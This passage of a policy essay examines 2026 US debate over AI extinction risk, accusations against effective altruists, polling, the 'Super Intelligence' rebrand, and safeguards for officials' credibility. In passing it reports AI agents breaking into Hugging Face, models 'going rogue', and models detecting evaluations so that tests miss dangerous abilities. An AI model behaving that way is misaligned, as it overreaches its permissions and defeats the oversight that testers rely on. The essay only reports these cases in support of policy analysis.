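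The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the US military into submission. Forlini quotes the accusation beside the September remarks, but it appears to date from February, when Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on military use. He was therefore complaining about a contract, not forecasts of extinction.

There are signs that the White House planned some of this. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Jamil quotes an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", presumably a reference to its work on animal welfare. Effective altruists were a convenient target because most leaned left (70% in a 2024 survey by the movement's own forum) and the left was not quick to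 defend them. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, written for *The Nation*, that the movement's excesses were far worse than its pessimism about AI.

Over the year, officials had offered several explanations of who was behind the alarm.

| Date | Speaker | Alleged source of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic, seeking rules that damage start-ups |
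| October 2025 | Krishnan | An AI safety lobby angry about its lost influence |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Donors linked to effective altruism |
| September 2026 | Sacks and his podcast co-hosts | A "psyop" tied to the election season and the threat from open-source AI |
| September 2026 | Trump | Democrats stoking panic, to China's benefit |

These explanations could overlap, but two of them conflict. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A year earlier, Sacks had in effect answered him by arguing that a company may want rules that hurt its competitors more than they hurt it. But if strong rules would bankrupt the labs, profit can't be the labs' reason for asking for them. Trump meant his question as an insult to the chief executives' business sense, but it is one of the better arguments that they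 were sincere.

The suggestion about open-source AI makes more commercial sense. Free models take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a rule that slowed everyone down could protect the companies already ahead. Sacks and his co-hosts would still have needed evidence that the labs were acting for this reason.

### The argument about China and growth

The administration also had a policy argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Trump thinks the winner will take everything. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying the race was "probably not going to have a second place". If that is right, a pause that only American labs observe would be a serious mistake.

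The other half of the argument is about money. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Officials also worried that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had been supporting. Shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, when investors considered the possibility of a slower build-out.

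The labs' leaders took China into account. Altman wrote that the labs would need the government's help with international coordination, so he and Trump disagreed partly about whether China would ever cooperate. Trump claimed that President Xi had just announced that China would let nothing stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had said this.

One can believe all of this and still think that AI might escape human control. The harm from losing a race is a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. By using the word "hoax", Trump could avoid weighing that harm against the risk of losing control of AI.

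The public seems to weigh them differently from him. In an October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

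### Sacks's investments and the industry's money

Critics made a similar charge against Sacks. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. He worked for the government part-time and had kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House had given him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. The newspaper objected that his public filings did not show when he had sold them or what his remaining stakes were worth.

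Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had debunked its accusations in detail during five months of questions from reporters. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

The criminal statute on conflicts of interest allows waivers like those Sacks received, which is a good answer to any suggestion that he broke the law. The waivers do less to address the suspicion of industry influence, because a waiver lets an official take part in a decision while he still has a financial stake in it. His terms were therefore looser than those of Ian Hogarth, who had to sell his Anthropic shares, or Jacob Helberg, who had to recuse himself.

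Sacks had also favoured light regulation of technology long before he joined the government, so his opinions may have led to his investments rather than the other way round. This defence applies equally well to Sacks and Ben Buchanan, though Sacks did not extend it to the Biden officials whom Anthropic had hired.

Opponents of regulation have rich patrons too. Leading the Future, the super PAC whose sister group paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main backers. A map of this money in Weiss-Blatt's style would have Nvidia, Meta and the venture capital firms in the middle, and it would have the same limits as hers. It would show who pays for the message that regulation will hand victory to China, but not whether Trump or Sacks believes it because of the payments.

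The two networks differ in motive. Most of the backers of Leading the Future would lose money under strict rules, while most of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map would gain little from them, although Moskovitz may be an exception because he has a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic, which also finances election spending, should be grouped with the companies.

### What the Politico poll measured

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*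 (2026). Worry was only somewhat more common among Kamala Harris's voters (70%) than among Trump's (60%).

Pollsters also asked Americans why AI leaders warn that AI could kill everyone. About half of respondents thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The marketing explanation is therefore a minority view among the public, however common it is among commentators.

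Forlini cites the 63% as a sign that anti-AI sentiment had grown since the administration began its campaign, but the poll can't show growth because Politico published a single wave, with no earlier result to compare it with. Fieldwork also started the day before Trump's posts and ended on about the day the Defense Department's slogan became news, so many respondents probably answered before they had heard of either. Even a rise would have been hard to interpret, because Amodei's essay and the uproar over Coxon came in the same few days.

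Comparing it with other polls does not help much, because the answer depends heavily on the question. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll from the early summer with a far lower figure, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher one at the end of September.

| Poll | When | What respondents said | Share |
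|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

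Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably call the risk moderate and extinction unlikely, so the difference between the second and third rows doesn't show that fear more than doubled in a summer. The Argument's poll also found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, so even widespread fear may not create much political pressure.

To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it, or show the posts to a random half of a sample and compare the answers. The YouGov result does show that fear of this kind was widespread almost a year before the campaign, so the administration did not create it by attacking effective altruists.

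### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official term

A week after his "Hoax Buster" posts, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super". He had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. On September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that made this change the policy throughout the executive branch. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who made a separate accord.

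The order covers official letters, reports, websites and public statements, except where a statute uses the old term. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so the new term also applies to email spam filters in federal documents.

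Many of the warnings that Trump called a hoax used "superintelligence" as their main word, in its older and much stronger sense. The executive branch made the word compulsory in the same month that its officials attributed one view of the dangers of superintelligence to a network of donors. An official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the older sense now has to explain that they don't mean software such as spam filters.

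The order says the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Critics would have called that marketing if a lab had written it. Several companies liked the term. Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term when he presented Meta's results. But nobody has shown that a company asked for the order, and Trump's dislike of the old name is enough to explain it.

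Compliance has been patchy. The State Department's page on Pax Silica uses both terms, and half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". On December 4 he also said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

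## Whether suspicion keeps officials from discussing AGI

If attacks like the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruists frighten officials, some of them should have gone quiet about AGI. Suspicion could have four different effects:

1. Officials say nothing about AGI.
2. They raise the subject but avoid the term, and talk about China or cyberattacks instead.
3. They speak plainly, and listeners discount what they say.
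4. Governments pass over qualified people, or those people never apply.

The evidence on all four is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have measured any of them. Most of the evidence comes from legislators and the campaigners who lobby them. Civil servants and intelligence officials probably have more reason to keep quiet, because they can't appeal to voters if a minister or a newspaper attacks them. They are also less free to explain why they kept quiet.

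### What lawmakers told campaigners

The fullest account comes from ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI asked the people it briefed to support a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and staff to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

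lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign by May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The first ten or so were the hardest to get, because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. Numbers then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues.

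This looks more like fear of standing alone than fear of being called a donor's mouthpiece. Having many colleagues on the list makes an odd opinion respectable. It would do less to reassure an MP who feared seeming part of an organised campaign, since signing with 100 others looks more organised. But García Martínez also gives some of the credit to news about sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

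The statement also cites the chief executives of leading AI companies, alongside scientists and Nobel laureates, as authorities on the risk of extinction, so the signers were willing to rely partly on people whom critics accuse of marketing. However, the sentence citing them only reports what they have said, so an MP could sign the statement without making a forecast.

ControlAI has an interest in this account because legislators are more likely to speak up if they think doing so is safe. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The sample is also skewed, since an MP afraid of any association with the subject would probably have declined the meeting.

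In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), García Martínez recalled parliamentarians arguing that technology executives were hyping AI to attract investment. This is the third effect, but the parliamentarians were discounting what executives said, not what other officials said. Neither post describes an MP who kept quiet for fear of the same accusation.

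*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) contains the clearest example of an official in Washington discounting warnings about AI. The senior Democrat on a congressional committee said of Jacob Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker objected to the forecast, not to anyone's funding, and insisted on anonymity in order to speak candidly. The insistence on anonymity may mean that by September 2026, at least among Democrats, doubting the warnings had become the awkward position.

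### Talking about something else

Competition with China is the most common alternative to talking about AGI. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told colleagues that America was in an AI arms race with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes such remarks as routine. Another Republican, Blake Moore, worried that the phrase "arms race" was already losing its impact.

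Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that America was in two AI races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025). He thought the second got less attention because it was unprecedented and harder to understand. This explanation is one former official's opinion and does not involve suspicion.

Some members of that committee discussed AGI openly. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and then defined AGI for his colleagues (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, calling artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought the hearing was the most serious discussion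 of AGI that Congress had ever held. By contrast, thezvi complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that there was almost nothing about catastrophic risk in that hearing.

García Martínez also quotes a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, the British minister who renamed the AI Safety Institute, warned that losing control of advanced AI, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", would be catastrophic. If Kyle was choosing his words to avoid suspicion, he still used the term AGI.

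Officials can also avoid the term "AGI" for reasons unrelated to suspicion. García Martínez advises campaigners to replace such jargon with plain explanations because few parliamentarians know what it means. Counting uses of the term would not distinguish someone following that advice from someone afraid to use it.

### Counting the members who discuss AGI

No one seems to have published a count of AGI mentions in congressional hearings, bills or Hansard (the British Parliament's record). The closest substitutes classify legislators instead of counting words.

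*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. The first model found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, about 4% of Congress.

| | Take AGI seriously | Of these, concerned only or mainly about China |
|---|---|---|
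| Democrats | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 6 |
| Independent (Bernie Sanders) | 1 | 0 |

Party therefore seems to affect what members say about AGI more than whether they mention it. The author checked the quotations used in the post but called the scores noisy, and a commenter warned that politicians' public statements are not the same as their beliefs. The 151 may include some who were afraid to speak, but surely also include many who had nothing to say.

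For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their statements and bills, then emailed all of Congress to ask whether her labels were right. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical.

Anxious Democratic staffers called and wrote to Mathur to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. Representative Dave Min was one of those who moved. He had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands", and his reply to Mathur also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". This is good evidence that some lawmakers soften their position when someone is about to label it. But they were worried about looking hostile to AI rather than captured by outside interests, and Mathur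 suggests that the AI industry's campaign money was part of the reason.

In 2023, Politico published an article about Horizon fellows working for senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The next year, the three joined Chuck Schumer in calling for an assessment of how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The comparison is rough, but the article evidently didn't deter them from discussing AGI. A critic could reply that the fellows had got what they wanted, but that would be evidence that the fellows had influence, not that suspicion kept the senators quiet.

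Word counts started now would also be hard to interpret. Since Trump's order of September 2026, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document may refer to any AI system, so a rise in the term after that date would mostly reflect compliance with the order.

### Alex Bores's campaign for Congress

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates the largest AI developers. He ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

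Other groups, which Anthropic partly funded, then spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores still lost the June 23 primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026).

The race is weak evidence that attacks by the industry end careers. AI-linked groups spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him, and many things besides AI affect the result of a crowded local primary. Bores also faced opposition spending, which is a different threat from suspicion. Leading the Future objected to him because he had written a law, and it might never have noticed a legislator who only talked about AGI.

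It is unclear whether Bores's opponents accused him of serving effective altruists or Anthropic, though they could have cited the spending on his behalf to support the second accusation. His past job at Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement, could also have caused him trouble. A legislator watching the race might have concluded that one part of the industry will attack anyone who regulates AI, and that anyone who accepts help from another part will look bought. Suspicion could plausibly discourage people in this way, but no legislator is on record as having been discouraged.

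### Lawmakers who kept speaking

Bernie Sanders kept speaking publicly about AI after Trump called the danger a hoax. The next day he spoke at a Washington conference on AI legislation, and on September 23, 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and other cases of AI models "going rogue", as quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He and Richard Blumenthal also have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Blumenthal hosted the Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI in 2023, and three years later he was still working on AI with Hawley.

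But these three senators are not representative of officials in general. Sanders and Hawley are well-known critics of big technology companies, so few people would believe either was repeating a lab's marketing. All three are also established and have other causes. A junior member whose only AI adviser is paid by a foundation has much more to fear from the accusation.

Politicians can also gain from discussing the subject. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes AI as a fast way to win name recognition and credibility within one's party. A senator may decide that the attention is worth some suspicion, but a civil servant who gives the same warning faces suspicion with no electoral benefit.

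### Other reasons to stay quiet

Lack of expertise is the best-documented alternative explanation. García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most had used chatbots only for simple tasks. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Congress had its own technology advisers until it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap. The anonymous Democrat who doubted Coxon thought it would be "a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do it for them.

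If ignorance keeps members of Congress quiet, those who know more should say more, and they seem to. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts three members with technical training among the strongest on AI safety: Bill Foster, a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, and Don Beyer, who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning. But Beyer may have been interested in AI before he studied it, so these examples are weak evidence that expertise leads members to speak.

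Some of the remaining reluctance comes from genuine doubt. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that when Lieu became less supportive of regulation in 2024, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. After the Hugging Face break-in, he introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models. His earlier caution seems to have been a request for evidence, which the break-in supplied. If he had feared suspicion, he would have had more reason to stay quiet in 2026, when the accusations were louder.

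Party loyalty matters more among Republicans. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears of extinction overstated and that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch the day after Trump's posts. Senator Thom Tillis did object to the word "hoax", but he was retiring and no longer needed Trump's goodwill. Hawley is the obvious exception. A Republican who stays quiet to avoid contradicting the president may be hard to distinguish from one who fears being called an effective altruist, especially since the administration treats the two as nearly the same offence.

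Fear of ridicule is the hardest to separate from suspicion, because ridicule and suspicion both make a speaker less credible. They call for different remedies, though. Colleagues who speak first can protect an official from ridicule, as ControlAI's early supporters apparently did for later ones, but they can't remove a financial tie.

### Why silence is hard to measure

Officials who avoid discussing AGI because they fear looking captured by industry or philanthropic funders leave no record of what they would have said, and they have little reason to admit the fear. Even a large rise in talk about AGI would not show that suspicion had no effect. Suppose that without any suspicion 40 legislators would have discussed AGI in one year and 200 in the next, and that suspicion keeps a quarter of them silent each year. An observer would see the number of speakers rise from 30 to 150 and might conclude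 that nobody was afraid, even though the number kept silent had risen from 10 to 50.

Collin Burns's removal from the government's testing centre is the clearest sign that a qualified person can lose a job because of suspicion, but the reported objection was to his former employer, not to anything he had said about AGI. Nobody knows how many people decided not to apply after seeing this. Officials can also stop speaking because someone tells them to, as when the White House largely halted the centre's public reports.

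Researchers could learn more with a list experiment, a method for asking about things people dislike admitting. They would show half of a random sample of officials four ordinary reasons for leaving AGI out of a speech, such as lack of time. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, the fear of being called a mouthpiece for AI companies or donors. Each official would report only how many reasons applied, so no one would have to admit to the fear. If the averages were 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of the officials would have it. The method needs a large sample, and it might be difficult to recruit several hundred officials because the same fear could make them unwilling to answer questions about AGI.

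## How officials try to protect AGI warnings from the charge

Officials who warn about AGI can try to make their warnings harder to dismiss. Some safeguards concern their money and past jobs and are mostly meant to counter the charge of serving a donor or a company, while others concern their evidence and are meant to counter the charge of repeating a lab's marketing. Nobody appears to have measured how well any of these safeguards work for AGI, so most of what is known about them comes from medicine, economics and laboratory games.

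### Disclosure and the coin jars

The easiest safeguard is for officials to disclose who pays them and who used to. Britain published registers of interests for Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, and US senators must report who pays their fellows. Disclosure lets officials answer the charge that they are hiding something, and it requires little beyond paperwork and some loss of privacy.

Governments disagree about how much disclosure of conflicts of interest should cover. In June 2025, a draft of the resolution creating the UN's AI panel only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest" (United Nations, 2025). A draft dated July 17 required disclosure but no longer mentioned perceived conflicts, which cause much of the suspicion of officials who discuss AGI.

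Disclosure protects listeners only if they know how far to discount what they hear. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

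Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of their estimators read a notice in large bold type disclosing this. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
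| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict raised their suggestions by another $4 when the estimator knew about the conflict, while estimators increased their discount by only about $2.50. The guesses in the last column average almost exactly the true value, but individual guesses were further from it. Estimators' earnings fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

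Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel free to push their own interest once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The students tended to undervalue the jars, so some of the exaggeration brought their guesses closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this by using local houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested $236,137 if the estimator didn't know about this incentive and $255,394 if the estimator did.

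Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias if listeners get feedback and can punish bad advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that the advisers in those experiments were obviously lying, because their advice fell outside a range they knew to be correct. Most real bias is unintentional and much harder to catch. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar game in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse.

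### Listeners who discount too much

Disclosure can also lead people to dismiss good evidence. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

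The doctors recognised the better trials and trusted them more, but they trusted industry-funded trials less even when the methods were rigorous. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

The discount may have been rational, because readers of a summary can't see whether a company withheld data or hired a ghostwriter, and companies have done both. But The Incidental Economist points out that a list of scandals doesn't show how large the discount should be.

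Doctors don't always react this way. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable they thought a trial was. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

In a newer and broader experiment, Barrios and colleagues described research findings to academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public, then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. For economics findings, it fell by 34% among the public and 25% among leading economists.

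The size of a payment made little difference to trust compared with the funder's control over the research. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. If a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but if it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. An official with a controversial funder might therefore gain more trust by publishing a contract that denies the funder any say than by taking a smaller grant.

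Barrios and colleagues also found that financial economists minded a $1 million consulting fee from a finance company much less than other economists did. People seem to excuse conflicts of interest that are common in their own field, which is a good reason not to leave AI researchers to judge each other's ties.

No published experiment seems to have tested how funding disclosures affect trust in AI experts. The closest evidence is a survey of American adults described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. Respondents rated AI scientists below climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences, a worry that disclosing grants would do little to address. On unintended consequences, AI scientists scored 2.33 out of 5 in 2025 and climate scientists 2.99, according to ScienceBlog's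 *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*.

The older experiments apply only partly to AGI. The coin-jar advisers were anonymous students playing for a few dollars. Disclosure is more useful in politics than in that game because journalists can use it to check an official's record. But nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2032 until 2032, so an official who leans towards an early date has the deniability that Cain and Banker think makes disclosure fail.

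The doctors in Kesselheim's study could also judge a trial's methods for themselves. Most legislators can't do that with an AI evaluation, so they are probably more likely to go by who paid for it.

### Shares, salaries and waiting periods

An official who sells their shares, as Hogarth did with his Anthropic stake, removes the financial motive. This answers the charge that they will profit from alarm or hype, but not the charge that they serve a donor. Selling can cost the official a great deal of money, which may put off people who got rich by understanding the industry early.

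Recusal is easier, but it works as poorly for a speech about AGI as it did for Clifford's industry-wide plan, because the speech affects every lab at once. If the official has a tie that listeners will care about, the practical equivalent of recusal is to let a colleague without such a tie give the briefing.

Paying salaries from public money addresses the suspicion that Horizon's fellows attracted. Britain pays staff at its AI Security Institute this way, and the US government reimbursed Georgetown University for Ben Buchanan's salary. The sums are small by government standards. Fifty fellows at Horizon's current rate of $130,000 would cost Congress $6.5 million a year before benefits, although that is more than half of what Congress gives the government's own AI testing centre. Public salaries would not settle questions about who trained the fellows and who chose the pool they came from.

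If a donor pays for a fellow, the host can limit what the fellow works on, as the Senate's ethics rule does. The strictest limit would bar AI fellows from working on AI, which would leave them of little use to a senator. The findings on control suggest a milder version, in which the funder has no contact with fellows about policy and the host office publishes what they work on. That would address the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders, but not the suspicion that it got its way by choosing them.

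Cooling-off periods address the suspicion that an official is pleasing a former or future employer. American rules restrict former officials' lobbying but not their employment, so they did not stop Buchanan from advising Anthropic. Preventing such moves would require banning former officials from lab jobs for a year or two. Governments would then have to pay people to wait, or accept that fewer would apply for government jobs.

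AI also changes a lot in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An expert who sat out those months would have come back with badly outdated knowledge.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

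A balanced panel lets an official cite a group instead of a single adviser or company. The best-developed example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and Yoshua Bengio chairs. UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its rules:

- The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the text.
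- Reports must be open about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs".
- Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members can have their disagreements printed in a footnote or an appendix.
- Reports must explain where experts disagree and may not recommend policies.

The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, none of whom listed a frontier lab as their affiliation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept. This arrangement is sensible because the labs can correct mistakes about their own models without controlling the conclusions.

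It answers the charge of lab marketing better than the charge of donor influence. The edition gives each writer's affiliation, but an affiliation doesn't show who funds the employer, where the person worked before or what shares they own. One writer came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded. The contributors did disagree about AI, though. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly.

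The process is slow, as the half-hour figure shows. It also depends heavily on Bengio, who chairs this report, co-chairs the UN's panel, and was the only scientist the European Commission named in support of Ursula von der Leyen's forecast. An official who cites all three as independent authorities is relying partly on the same person each time.

### Tests and incidents

Government testing answers the marketing charge most directly, because officials can report what public employees saw a model do. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both exist partly for this purpose. Both are expensive and need staff whom the labs also want, and they can test the newest closed models only if the labs agree. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) similarly criticizes technology companies in general for restricting access to the data that policymakers need.

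Governments can reduce their reliance on AI labs' cooperation by testing open-weight models, which they can download without anyone's permission. Outside researchers can then repeat the tests. The best open-weight models are some months behind the closed ones, so the evidence is somewhat out of date.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that tests could still miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even a perfect test measures only what a model can do today, so an official who wants to say when AGI will arrive has to add a forecast.

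An official can avoid forecasting by talking about something that has already happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN panel based its first brief on the case, and Representative Ted Lieu cited it in support of his "kill switch" bill. This is a strong reply to the charge of criti-hype, because people can worry about a break-in without believing a company's promises about the future.

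The drawback of relying on incidents is that the warning comes after the damage. Incidents also show particular failures and provide little evidence about AGI, and much of the information about them comes from the companies. An official who relies on a company's account of its own accident should disclose this.

### Two versions of a briefing

Suppose an official wants to brief a legislature on when AGI might arrive. Both briefings below are invented, as are all the numbers in them. The quick version goes like this:

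> The heads of the three leading AI companies expect AGI within two years. They know this technology better than anyone. We must prepare now.

This has the same fault as von der Leyen's budget speech. The forecast may well be right, but all three sources gain if people believe it, the official hasn't defined AGI, and a listener has no way to check anything. The longer version takes more work:

> By AGI I mean AI that can do almost any job done at a computer as well as a competent professional. Our testers gave 200 such jobs to the best model that anyone can download, and it completed 110 of them to a professional standard. A year ago the best such model completed 60. The companies' own models are probably some months ahead, and we have tested only two of them. We also asked 40 forecasters, none of whom works for an AI company or owns shares in one. Half of them expect AGI between 2029 and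 2041. Ten expect it sooner and ten later, including four who doubt that current methods will ever achieve it. Those four explain why in the annex, in their own words. Company executives mostly expect AGI earlier, and we list their forecasts separately. If the best downloadable model completes fewer than 120 jobs next year, we will move our dates later. The state pays my salary. Until last year a foundation that campaigns on AI risk paid it. Two of our nine testers used to work for AI companies, and they did not mark those companies' models.

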